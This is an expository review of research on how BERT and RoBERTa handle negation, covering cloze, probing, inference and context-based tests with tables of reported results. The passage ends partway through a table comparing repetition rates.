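# Negation in text-only language models: what tests of BERT-style encoders show, and what they imply for multimodal errors

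## What negation does, and how text encoders are tested on it

Negation turns a statement into its denial. English does this mostly with "not", but also with "never", "no longer", "without" and prefixes such as "un-". Between 9 and 32 per cent of sentences contain negation, depending on the collection of English text (Sineva, Grünewald and colleagues, 2021, *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution*). Language models, which learn by predicting words in large amounts of text, often handle negation badly, and may give the same answer after "not" is added to a sentence.

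Researchers have studied the problem closely in BERT, which Google released in 2018, and in RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with the same design and much more training. Both are text encoders, networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) for other software to use. Models that process images as well as text, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, also have a text encoder, so they can misinterpret "no dog" even when they process the image correctly. Handling negation involves several abilities, and a model may have one without another. Some experiments appear to disagree because they measured different abilities.

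### What "not" does to a sentence

Horn and Wansing's *Negation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes negation in classical logic as an operator that makes a true statement false and a false statement true. "A robin is a bird" is true, so "A robin is not a bird" is false. "A robin is a tree" is false, so "A robin is not a tree" is true.

A negated sentence rules something out without specifying what holds instead. "A robin is a ..." has few good endings, such as "bird" and perhaps "songbird" or "thrush", while "A robin is not a ..." has thousands, from "tree" to "planet". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering a negated question therefore takes two steps, rejecting one answer and finding another.

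A true ending to a negated sentence can still be odd, because people seldom deny something nobody supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments in which readers coped better with a negation when the denied statement was at least plausible ("The whale is not a fish" compared with "The whale is not a bird"). "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write it, which complicates testing models that learn from what people write.

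A negation cue is the word, phrase or affix that negates. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, sort English cues into single-word ("She did not manage to open it"), multi-word ("It is no longer open to the public") and affixal ("Everyone felt uncomfortable inside"). Their list has 214 cues, of which 167 are affixal and 11 are multi-word. In the Wikipedia sentences they collected, "not" accounts for about 42 per cent of the single-word cases, while "unable", the most common affixal cue, accounts for about 10 per cent of the affixal ones. Earlier attempts to improve models focused on "not", "n't" and "never", so findings about "not" may not carry over to "unable" or "no longer".

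Scope is the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue reverses. In "Mary does not like pizza", an example from Sineva and colleagues, the scope is the whole statement that Mary likes pizza. Scope can also cover only part of a sentence. In "The museum is not open but the café is", the cue does not affect the clause about the café. Scope can include words before the cue, as in "Mary came to the lecture with no books", which means the same as "Mary did not come to the lecture with books". Annotators disagree on the exact boundary. One widely used scheme includes the subject of the sentence in the scope and another excludes it, so the same model output can be right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

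Some negation cues also don't simply reverse a sentence's truth value. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" can both be false, if his judgement is middling, whereas "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" cannot. For a similar reason, "she is not unhappy" does not mean "she is happy". A test that treats every cue as a simple reversal will mark some correct answers as errors.

### How BERT fills a blank

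Suppose the input is "A robin is not a ___." The software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It adds special markers at the start and end, and puts a mask token in the blank. Each token then gets a vector, which is the sum of three vectors that BERT learned in training: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. At this stage, the mask token's vector contains no information about robins or about "not".

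The smaller version of BERT then processes the vectors through 12 layers, and the larger version through 24. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence, to the left and to the right. The last layer produces a contextual embedding for each token, which is a vector for that token in that particular sentence. "Robin" therefore has different vectors in a sentence about birds and a sentence about Batman. By the last layer, the vector at the blank can reflect both "robin" and "not".

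An output layer then turns the vector at the blank into a score *s* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*w*) = exp(*s*<sub>*w*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>)

The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so P(tree)/P(bird) = exp(*s*<sub>tree</sub> − *s*<sub>bird</sub>). To prefer "tree" to "bird" in the negated sentence, BERT has to compute a higher score for "tree". The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because it processes "not" like any other token, and training determines how much "not" changes the scores.

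That training is masked language modelling. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random for BERT to predict. They replaced 80 per cent of the picked tokens with the mask token and 10 per cent with a random token, and left the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask token never appears when the model is used on ordinary tasks. Training rewarded BERT for giving the original token a high probability, whether or not that token made the sentence true. BERT also learned to judge whether one segment of text followed another in the source.

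In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task but changed most other parts of its training. They drew new masks each time a text came up, whereas BERT had cycled through ten fixed patterns. They also dropped the task of judging whether one segment followed another, increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes, raised the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000, and adopted a vocabulary of 50,000 units built from bytes. If BERT and RoBERTa models of the same size differ on a negation test, the cause is probably the data or the training recipe, but the comparison can't show which change mattered because so many were made together.

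Masked language modelling trains a model to fill in blanks. To make it label sentences or answer questions, developers usually fine-tune it, which means adding a small output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. In a typical case, natural language inference (NLI), the model takes two sentences as a single sequence, and the new layer uses the vector at the opening marker to classify whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the smaller BERT, this layer adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million. The network can still learn things about "not" from the labelled examples that it did not learn in pretraining, so a fine-tuned model's score reflects both stages of training.

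### Four kinds of test

Many negation tests use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. For example, a test might pair "A robin is a ___" with "A robin is not a ___". Any difference in output must then come from the negation.

Cloze tests check which words a model predicts for a blank. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, built one from 18 nouns and nine categories that psychologists had used with human readers in 1983. Because negated contexts are "highly unconstraining", no single word could count as the answer, so Ettinger gave each negated sentence one true ending and one false one and checked which had the higher probability. For BERT, it was always the false one. The method has the advantage of testing the pretrained model directly, without further training that could affect the result. A failure shows that "not" did not change the prediction enough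 in those sentences, but the model's vectors may still contain information about "not". A pass can also be poor evidence that the model handles negation, if the sentence resembles a stock phrase common in the model's training data.

Diagnostic classifiers are used to test a model's internal vectors rather than its predictions. The researcher freezes the model, collects vectors from one of its layers, and trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the sentence contains a negation cue. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what such results can support, which is less than early users assumed. High accuracy means that the information can be extracted from the vectors, but the model may not use it. High accuracy can also come from the classifier memorising its training examples. One check is to retrain it on randomly assigned labels, which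 it can learn only by memorising. The gap between the two accuracies is more informative than the first accuracy alone. If the classifier fails, a more powerful one might still find the property.

In this field, "probing" can mean either method. Belinkov's probes are classifiers, while those in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) are cloze tests.

Task test suites are sets of questions or NLI problems whose answers depend on negation. They come closest to measuring what a user of the model would care about. CondaQA, for instance, contains questions about passages and slightly edited versions of them, and its metrics include how often a model gets every item in such a group right. Tan and Blanco fine-tuned the larger BERT on CondaQA and measured 46.8 per cent accuracy on individual questions but only 2.2 per cent on whole groups, which suggests that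 the model answered many individual questions correctly with little use of the negation.

Tan and Blanco found that fine-tuning encoders on the training examples from two NLI suites, NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, raised their scores above 99 per cent on several test subsets. The scores no longer separated one model from another, so Tan and Blanco switched to a general NLI training set. Such high scores show that an encoder can learn a suite's pattern from examples, but they are weak evidence that it will handle negation elsewhere. Low scores also need care, because a model may fail when a passage is hard or when it lacks a fact. Its score on matching questions without negation helps to distinguish these causes from trouble with negation.

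Sentence-embedding comparisons test a stricter requirement. The encoder compresses each text into one vector, and software compares two texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. NevIR, a test of document search, supplies two queries and two documents that differ in a negation, and checks whether each query's vector lies closer to the right document. An encoder passes if the distinction survives compression and is large enough to change the ranking. If it fails, the test doesn't show whether the encoder never represented the negation or lost it while producing the single vector. Results also depend heavily on which vector is used. Devlin and colleagues themselves warn that the vector at BERT's opening marker is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Because a sentence and its negation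 share a topic, high similarity between them is a mistake only when the task depends on what the negation excludes.

### Sensitivity and accuracy

In the robin pair, suppose we compare only the words "bird" and "tree". The model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% in "A robin is a ___", and 60% and 40% once "not" is added. The negation has a large effect, cutting the odds on "bird" nearly thirteenfold, from 19:1 to 1.5:1. But the model still ranks "bird" above "tree", even though "bird" is now the wrong answer.

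*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that separate these facts, both based on the scores that go into softmax. Let *d* be the score of the negated sentence's right answer ("tree") minus the score of its wrong one ("bird"). The model is sensitive to negation if adding "not" raises *d*, which means its preference moves towards the right answer. It is accurate under negation if *d* is above zero with "not" in place, which means it prefers the right answer. In the example, *d* rises from about −2.94 to −0.41. Adding "not" closes about 86 per cent of the gap between the two scores, but the model still prefers "bird", so it is sensitive but not accurate.

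Zhou and colleagues found this behaviour in real models. They tested six openly available generative models, all more recent than BERT, on 648 minimal pairs. Mistral-7B was sensitive in 95.1 per cent of pairs but accurate on 45.2 per cent of the negated prompts, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two candidate answers.

Conversely, a model that preferred "tree" to "bird" in every sentence would have perfect accuracy under negation on this pair but no sensitivity. It would get the affirmative sentence wrong, so a score on negated sentences means little without the score on their affirmative partners.

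Papers define "sensitivity" differently. Ettinger uses it for the share of sentences in which the model gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one, which for negated sentences is accuracy under negation. Shivagunde and colleagues use it for the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction changes when "not" is added. By their measure, a model shows no sensitivity on the robin example if its top prediction is "bird" both times. Switching from "bird" to "robin" would count as sensitivity, even though both words make the negated sentence false. They found that the top prediction of GPT-3, a generative model from OpenAI, changed in every pair, but they scored correctness only on the affirmative sentences, so it is unknown how many of the new predictions were true.

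## Predicting the missing word in negated statements of fact

Two cloze tests from 2019, the year after BERT's release, gave early evidence that BERT often fails to account for "not". Ettinger's test is small and closely controlled, and checks whether a model ranks a true ending above a false one. Kassner and Schütze's (2019) test, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, is far larger and compares a model's predictions for a sentence with its predictions for the negated version. Both tests used models from 2018 and early 2019, but Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in recent generative models, which repeat their original answer after negation in 37 to 71 per cent of the cases they first got right.

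### True endings against false ones

Ettinger's test set, NEG-136, has 136 items, each a sentence with one possible ending. Seventy-two are simple statements about categories, made from the nouns in a 1983 experiment by Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (*Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*). Each of 18 nouns appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence has two possible endings, as in "A robin is (not) a bird/tree".

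The other 64 items use 16 sentence frames from *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008), which sorted its sentences by how natural the negation sounds. For example, "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy" sounds natural, while "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad" is true but odd. The scores below for these items are all multiples of 12.5 per cent, which implies eight natural frames and eight unnatural ones.

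Ettinger tested BERT-base and the larger BERT-large without fine-tuning, and put a full stop after the blank so that BERT would predict a single last word and not the start of a phrase. Both models had learned the relevant facts, since the right category was always among their top five predictions for the simple affirmative sentences. It came first only 38.9 per cent of the time for BERT-base and 44.4 per cent for BERT-large, but in every other case the top prediction repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is also true.

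Ettinger then compared only the two supplied endings. The percentages show how often BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

| Sentences | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| More natural | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

BERT got none of the 18 simple negated sentences right, while a model choosing at random would get about nine. It consistently favoured the word that goes with the subject, with or without "not" in between.

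BERT-large's top five predictions for "A robin is a" were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". The last three make the negated sentence true, so "not" changed some of the predictions, but the false endings "robin" and "bird" still ranked highest. BERT does respond to some other small grammatical words. Its top predictions all began with a vowel after "A hammer is not an" and with a consonant after "A hammer is not a".

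BERT-large was only partly successful on the natural sentences, although its scores were high. It preferred the true ending in all eight negated frames and in six of the eight affirmative ones. Adding "not" therefore reversed its preference in six frames. In the other two, it preferred the same word with or without "not", and that word happened to be right in the negated version. Its longer lists of predictions were also not always coherent. For example, its top five predictions after "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult".

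Ettinger doubted that naturalness itself caused the gap, and suggested that sentences of this kind are more frequent in BERT's training text. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure frequency. With eight frames in each group, a few familiar phrases could account for much of the gap.

Ettinger warned that such small sets call for cautious conclusions. To see how much the size mattered, Shivagunde and colleagues later expanded the 18 simple pairs into two larger sets, with 770 pairs made from a template and 750 that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers cleaned. On the original pairs, which *Life after BERT* (2022) had already used to test later models, adding "not" changed BERT-base's top prediction in 16.7 per cent of cases. The figure was 53.5 per cent on the template set and 35.9 per cent on the GPT-3 set. For RoBERTa-large, it rose from 50 per cent on the original pairs to 64.5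 and 69.5 per cent, respectively.

Shivagunde and colleagues concluded that small test sets might have skewed earlier findings. That seems right about how often negation changes BERT's top prediction. But they did not check whether the new predictions made the negated sentences true, so their larger test sets don't overturn Ettinger's result of 0 per cent.

### How people respond to the same sentences

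Ettinger chose these sentences because people's fast and slow responses to them can disagree. The fast response is a brain signal called the N400, a negative swing in scalp voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The less a word fits what came before, the larger the swing. For example, "socks" produces a large swing at the end of "He spread the warm bread with socks". The slow response is the reader's judgement of whether the sentence is true.

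In the 1983 experiment, people read sentences such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle" piece by piece and indicated whether each was true. *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of brain responses to negation, reports that they had less than a second to decide. "Vehicle" produced a larger N400 than "bird" after both "A sparrow is a" and "A sparrow is not a", so the larger response came with false endings in affirmative sentences but with true endings in negated ones. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the N400 reflects an early mismatch between the two nouns, and that readers process the negation only after they have understood the statement it denies.

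Nieuwland and Kuperberg suspected that the problem lay in the sentences, because people rarely need to be told that a sparrow is not a vehicle. They first had 30 students rate sentences from 1 to 5 for truth and for how natural they would be in conversation. True but unnatural negations, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", averaged 4.77 for truth and only 1.93 for naturalness. Their false counterparts, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very safe", averaged 1.25 for truth, so the students could tell true from false even when the sentences were unnatural.

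Nieuwland and Kuperberg then recorded the N400, a brain signal, in other students, who read the sentences without judging them. When the negation was natural, as in "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", false words produced a larger N400 than true words, as in affirmative sentences. When it was unnatural, true and false words produced similar responses. The N400 can therefore reflect "not" almost immediately, but in this experiment it did so only when the negation was natural.

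BERT's results look more like the N400 than like the students' ratings, because BERT and the N400 both adjusted to "not" only in the natural sentences. The resemblance is loose. Ettinger used only 16 of Nieuwland and Kuperberg's 240 frames, and in the less natural ones BERT always preferred the false ending, whereas the N400 was nearly the same for both endings. The N400 is also an intermediate reaction in a reader who usually goes on to judge the sentence correctly, while BERT's word probabilities are its final output.

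People usually judge negated sentences correctly, even in a hurry. Souza Filho and Hafri (2025), in *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, had 75 people quickly judge affirmative and negated sentences about coloured shapes, and accuracy exceeded 75 per cent in every condition. True negated sentences took longer to judge than false ones, but only when there was no mistake for the negation to correct.

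However, judging a sentence and completing it are different tasks. Someone who agrees that a robin is not a tree might never think of "tree" when completing "A robin is not a". Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers are more likely to meet an informative word such as "comfortable" or "cheap" than the trivially true "dangerous". A model that predicted human writing perfectly would also give "dangerous" a low probability. Ettinger's comparison with human judgement therefore shows that BERT's preferences don't follow truth, but it doesn't measure how well they match what people would write.

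### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze started from LAMA, a collection of cloze queries that Petroni and colleagues released in 2019 to test how many facts a language model can recall. Most LAMA queries come from templates such as "X was born in Y", where X becomes a person's name and Y becomes a mask token. Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or another negation into each template and into the queries that have no template. From one source, ConceptNet, they kept only the 2,996 of 11,458 queries that were easy to negate.

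The result was 42,867 negated queries, over 300 times as many items as in NEG-136. The wording varies little for a set this large, because 92 per cent of the queries come from 44 templates.

They ran five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, two versions of ELMo (a 2018 encoder with an older, recurrent design) and Transformer-XL (a 2019 model that predicts text from left to right). For each pair of queries they took two measurements. Top-1 overlap is the percentage of pairs in which the model's first choice is the same with and without the negation. Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, compares the whole order of the predictions. With *n* words, and *d* for the number of places each word moves between the two lists,

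ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the vocabulary has five words, and a model ranks them "fly, sing, talk, swim, read" after "Birds can". If changing "can" to "cannot" only swaps "talk" and "swim", each moves one place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the change instead moves "fly" to the bottom, "fly" drops four places and the other four words rise one place each, so Σ*d*² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ = 0.

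Rank correlation (ρ) has a weakness when the vocabulary is realistically large. With 20,000 words, moving the top word to the bottom and keeping the rest in order gives ρ = 0.9997, so a model could reject the right word and still have a nearly perfect correlation. High ρ shows that the negation barely changed the overall word ranking. Top-1 overlap is a better measure of whether the model dropped its original answer.

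These are the results for BERT-large. Most of the queries are from T-REx, a set of facts from Wikidata. In its many-to-one relations, several subjects can share an answer, and in its many-to-many relations, a subject can also have several answers.

| Facts | Queries | Rank correlation | Same top word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 0.883 | 20.1 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 0.568 | 0.3 |
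| Place of death | 765 | 0.870 | 13.2 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 0.472 | 22.7 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 0.848 | 45.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 0.889 | 54.2 |
| ConceptNet (everyday knowledge) | 2,996 | 0.886 | 31.3 |
| SQuAD (reworded quiz-style questions) | 305 | 0.865 | 41.9 |

The correlations were mostly high, but the top word stayed the same in at most about half of the pairs. The other designs generally kept the same top word more often, and the version of ELMo trained on more data did so in 89.4 per cent of the many-to-one pairs.

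The two low correlations have different explanations. For dates of birth, the template was an awkward bracketed phrase, "(not born in ...)", which rarely occurs in text, and the predictions were often nonsense, so the overlap of 0.3 per cent is not evidence that BERT handled the negation well. The one-to-one relations include capital cities, and for "The capital of X is not ..." BERT's top predictions were words such as "listed", "known" and "mentioned". These are sensible, because people write that a capital is not known more often than they write that it is not Paris.

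Negating a sentence sometimes raised the probability that BERT-large gave to a word the negation made wrong. The model completed "Birds can" with "fly", "sing" and "talk", and "Birds cannot" with "fly", "sing" and "speak". The probability of "fly" rose from about 61 to 74 per cent with the negation. The probability of "Plato" rose from about 22 per cent in "Platonism is named after ..." to about 79 per cent in "Platonism is not named after ...". The model did better with Lexus, completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW".

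A reviewer wondered whether the correlations were high for any two similar queries. To check, Kassner and Schütze paired queries that BERT-large answered correctly with other affirmative queries that had the same template but a different answer, such as "Einstein born in ..." and "Newton born in ...". The rankings for these pairs were significantly less alike than those for a query and its negation, except for one-to-one relations and dates of birth. The shared template therefore can't fully explain the high correlations, but this test doesn't show whether BERT ranked the one answer that the negation excludes any lower.

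### Do similar predictions show that BERT ignored "not"?

Kassner and Schütze assumed that the correct answers to a query and its negation should not overlap. That is true of correct answers, but many of BERT's answers were wrong. If BERT wrongly completes "X was born in" with "London", then completing "X was not born in" with the same word contradicts its first answer but produces a true sentence.

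*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter measure on the same queries. It counted an error only when the model's top prediction for the negated sentence was the recorded true answer, which makes that sentence false. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) repeated the measurement and added RoBERTa. The T-REx results, in per cent, were as follows.

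| Model | Measured by | True answer first, affirmative | Same true answer first, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Hosseini and colleagues | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| BERT-base | Rezaei and Blanco | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| BERT-large | Hosseini and colleagues | 30.8 | 23.0 |
| BERT-large | Rezaei and Blanco | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Rezaei and Blanco | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Rezaei and Blanco | 15.5 | 14.3 |

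Across the T-REx relations, BERT-large's top-1 overlap averages about 48 per cent. Only about half of that can come from repeating the recorded answer. The rest comes from repeating answers that were wrong for the original statement, or true answers that LAMA does not list. Overlap therefore overstates how many false sentences BERT produced.

BERT still does badly on the stricter figures. It put the true answer first in about 30 per cent of the affirmative queries, and put the same answer first in 21 to 25 per cent of the negated ones. RoBERTa had a lower error rate, but it also recalled far fewer facts, and its results for affirmative and negated queries were almost equal. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model could reach a 0 per cent error rate by answering at random whenever a query contained a negation.

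The SQuAD figures are less reliable. Hosseini and colleagues measured an 8 per cent error rate for BERT-large, while Rezaei and Blanco measured 15.8 per cent. There are only about 300 queries, so the two results differ by about two dozen answers.

Another objection is that thousands of words can correctly fill a negated blank. This weakens any argument from rank correlation, since a good model might leave most of its word ranking unchanged when "not" is added. The objection does not affect the stricter error rate, because a known true answer is wrong after "not" no matter how many other words would be acceptable. It also does not affect NEG-136, which compares only two endings.

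The models also could not abstain, as Kassner and Schütze acknowledge, because softmax always ranks some word first, even if the probabilities are spread thinly. BERT-large's top answer to "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ..." was "Paris", with a probability of about 9 per cent, which is too low to be fairly treated as a firm assertion. That explanation does not cover "Plato", which had a probability of 79 per cent. Kassner and Schütze found that probabilities were generally somewhat lower after negation, but no single cut-off separated the valid affirmative answers from the invalid negated ones, so someone using BERT as a source of facts could not have fixed the problem by discarding its less confident answers.

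Ettinger's forced-choice test doesn't depend on abstention in the same way, though it counts even a slight preference for the false ending as a failure. The score of 0 per cent shows that BERT preferred the false ending in all of those sentences, but not how strongly.

The hardest objection to answer is that BERT learned to predict words in existing text, where "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" are both rare. Kassner and Schütze suspected that when the training text contains few similar negated sentences, BERT predicts the word that usually completes similar affirmative ones. The sensible "capital" predictions and the good scores on natural sentences fit this account. Rarity may not explain everything, because a BERT model they trained from scratch on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences still generalised poorly to new ones.

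If the account is right, the two tests show that BERT often does not use the word "not" when it has little relevant text to imitate. They do not show that it is unable to process negation. Some of its false answers are also poor predictions of human text, though. People write "birds cannot fly" in sentences such as "Some birds cannot fly", but almost nobody writes "Platonism is not named after Plato", so a probability of 79 per cent for "Plato" is a poor prediction of what people write.

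Whether or not this objection is right, BERT's completions of negated sentences were factually unreliable, even when it had completed the affirmative versions correctly. BERT may do better when the surrounding text supplies the information it needs. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) in which some masked language models did respond to negation once they had enough context.

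## Using an exclusion stated in the context

Suppose a text says that Jessica doesn't like to sail, and then mentions something she does like to do. A reader can rule out sailing from the first statement alone. Two research groups have built cloze tests on this idea. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) found that most of the masked language models they tried could use such an exclusion, and argued that earlier tests had mistaken a different problem for a failure to handle negation. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023) repeated part of the experiment, found that its results depended heavily on incidental wording, and designed a stricter test. Only one of the four models they ran on it did reasonably well.

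### The objection to isolated sentences

Gubelmann and Handschuh argue from pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Their first premise is that whether a sentence is appropriate depends on the situation. "Birds cannot fly" is false in a biology lesson, but someone looking at ostriches might say it of the birds in view. Someone who hears that Barcelona cannot win the Champions League might answer sarcastically, "Oh yes, and birds cannot fly". These uses may be more common than "Birds cannot breastfeed", which is true but which people seldom have reason to say.

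The second premise is that an isolated test sentence doesn't specify a situation. Kassner and Schütze gave BERT "Birds cannot ___" with no surrounding text. People who read such a sentence assume a default setting, perhaps a primary-school lesson, in which "fly" is wrong. A model may not use the same setting, and could then predict "fly" even if it processes "cannot" correctly. So predicting "fly" doesn't show that a model can't process negation. A fair test has to include enough context to make one particular answer wrong in any setting.

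Human readers also handle a negation better when the denied statement was plausible. In a study described in *Contrary to Expectations*, readers found it easier to process a sentence denying that a boy's T-shirt was dirty when the story before it had strongly suggested it would be.

Gubelmann and Handschuh's items don't supply context of that kind, though. "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" gives the model a fact to use, but the denial is itself unprompted, because nobody had suggested that she sails.

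BERT may instead have failed the earlier tests because its stored knowledge strongly favours "fly" in any sentence about what birds can do. Kletz and colleagues point out that this knowledge may outweigh the effect of "cannot". An item about Jessica, an invented architect, removes both difficulties because it states the relevant fact and the model has no stored knowledge of her. A model that passes can use a negation, but we can't tell from the pass which difficulty caused the failures on isolated sentences.

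### How the items work

Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote 43 templates and expanded each into 9,100 sentences by inserting 100 first names and 91 professions. One negated item is "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___". In the matching affirmative item, Jessica tries to draw "as often as possible", and the second sentence is "So, she really does like to ___".

They chose the verb separately for every model, name and profession. They first gave the model a neutral sentence, "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___", and ranked its predictions. RoBERTa-large's top three were "draw" (21 per cent), "write" (16 per cent) and "travel" (15 per cent). The hardest item about Jessica the printer for that model therefore excludes "draw", its top prediction. Other versions exclude a verb about 50, 100 or 200 places further down, which the model would be unlikely to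 predict anyway.

The score is the repetition rate, the percentage of items in which the model's top prediction is a verb from the first sentence. Repeating the verb contradicts the text when the first sentence is negated, but is acceptable, though not required, when it is affirmative. A low rate after negated sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the negation unless the rate after affirmative sentences is clearly higher.

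BERT strongly tends to copy words from nearby text, which makes these items harder than they look. Kassner and Schütze showed this with "misprimes", misleading words placed before a query. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of about 82 per cent and "fly" about 8. When they put a wrong but plausible answer before many-to-one queries that BERT-large had answered correctly, it got 60 per cent of them wrong. With 20 short, neutral sentences between the misprime and the query, it still got 41 per cent wrong.

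In the negated items, the excluded verb appears a few words before the blank, and "like to" comes just before both. In the affirmative items, the first sentence has "tries to" instead. A model that simply copied from matching phrases would therefore repeat the verb more often after a negation. If a model repeats it less often, it does so despite the matching phrase.

### Gubelmann and Handschuh's results

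The best results came from a version of RoBERTa-large that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a negation and a word such as "but". In one of them, a footballer was selected for a tournament "but didn't play". They found these sentences by searching for "no", "none" and "n't", but not for the separate word "not", so the extra training favoured the contracted form that the test items also use.

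This model repeated an excluded verb in about 8 per cent of the negated items, and repeated a verb in about 52 per cent of the affirmative items. Most of the other models, including BERT and RoBERTa models without the extra training, also repeated verbs less often after a negation. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did not. The researchers left the untrained version of XLNet, another 2019 model, out of their main results because it often predicted punctuation marks.

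The figure of 8 per cent is an average over easy and hard items. The error rate was almost 14 per cent when the excluded verb was the one the model was otherwise most likely to predict, and under 3 per cent for less likely verbs. The difference was much larger for BERT-large with the same extra training, at almost 40 per cent against about 2. Most models can avoid a verb they were not going to predict, so the items that exclude the most likely verb are the better test of whether a model uses the exclusion.

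Later work found a similar pattern in a generative model. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using a particular word. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20 per cent, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 80 per cent.

Gubelmann and Handschuh then tried to distract the models by inserting a sentence before the blank. Some insertions repeated the excluded verb, as in "Of course, many people like to draw" or "Many people, but not Jessica, like to draw". Another, "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining", was irrelevant. The further-trained RoBERTa-large had an error rate of at most 12 per cent when the insertion repeated the verb, but 30 per cent after the irrelevant sentence. A further-trained XLNet had done about as well as RoBERTa-large on the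 basic items, but its error rate rose from 8 per cent to at least 43 per cent with the insertions.

BERT-large was also more sensitive to phrasing than RoBERTa-large. A native speaker who reviewed the templates suggested replacing a clumsy list ("doesn't like to swim, nor does she like to fish ...") with "doesn't like to swim, fish, or surf". Both versions exclude the same three verbs. BERT-large repeated an excluded verb about 15 percentage points more often with the clumsy version, while for RoBERTa-large the difference was just over 1 point.

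The most persuasive result comes from items that change the person. After a sentence about a man who doesn't like to draw, the text continues "Cleopatra does like to ___". "Draw" is now a natural answer, because the first sentence doesn't rule it out for Cleopatra. The RoBERTa models repeated the verb in about 86 per cent of these items, so they were not simply avoiding any verb that comes after "doesn't like to".

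Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that their best model understands negation, in the behavioural sense that it reacts to negated sentences about as competently as people do in varied circumstances. That conclusion is too strong, because a mention of the weather led the model to contradict the text in 30 per cent of cases, and people would not make that error so often. The results support the more modest claim that the model's predictions depend on the negation and on whom it concerns.

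### The effect of "really"

Kletz and colleagues objected that the affirmative and negated items are not minimal pairs. The first sentences use different verbs, "tries to" and "doesn't like to". The second sentence contains "really" in every affirmative template but in no negated one. A difference in repetition between the two sets could therefore come from the negation, from "really", or from both.

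To separate them, Kletz and colleagues reran the test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with the same second sentence after both kinds of first sentence. They used only each model's favourite verbs, removed "so" and "however", and tried all four combinations of "does" and "really". The table gives the repetition rates in per cent and the difference negation makes in percentage points.

| Second sentence | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated | Fall | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negated | Fall |
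|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 24.6 | 3.3 | 21.3 | 44.2 | 27.3 | 16.9 |
| She does like to ___ | 91.8 | 58.3 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 25.1 | 6.7 |
| She really likes to ___ | 99.6 | 73.6 | 26.0 | 94.1 | 25.3 | 68.8 |
| She really does like to ___ | 100 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 99.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |

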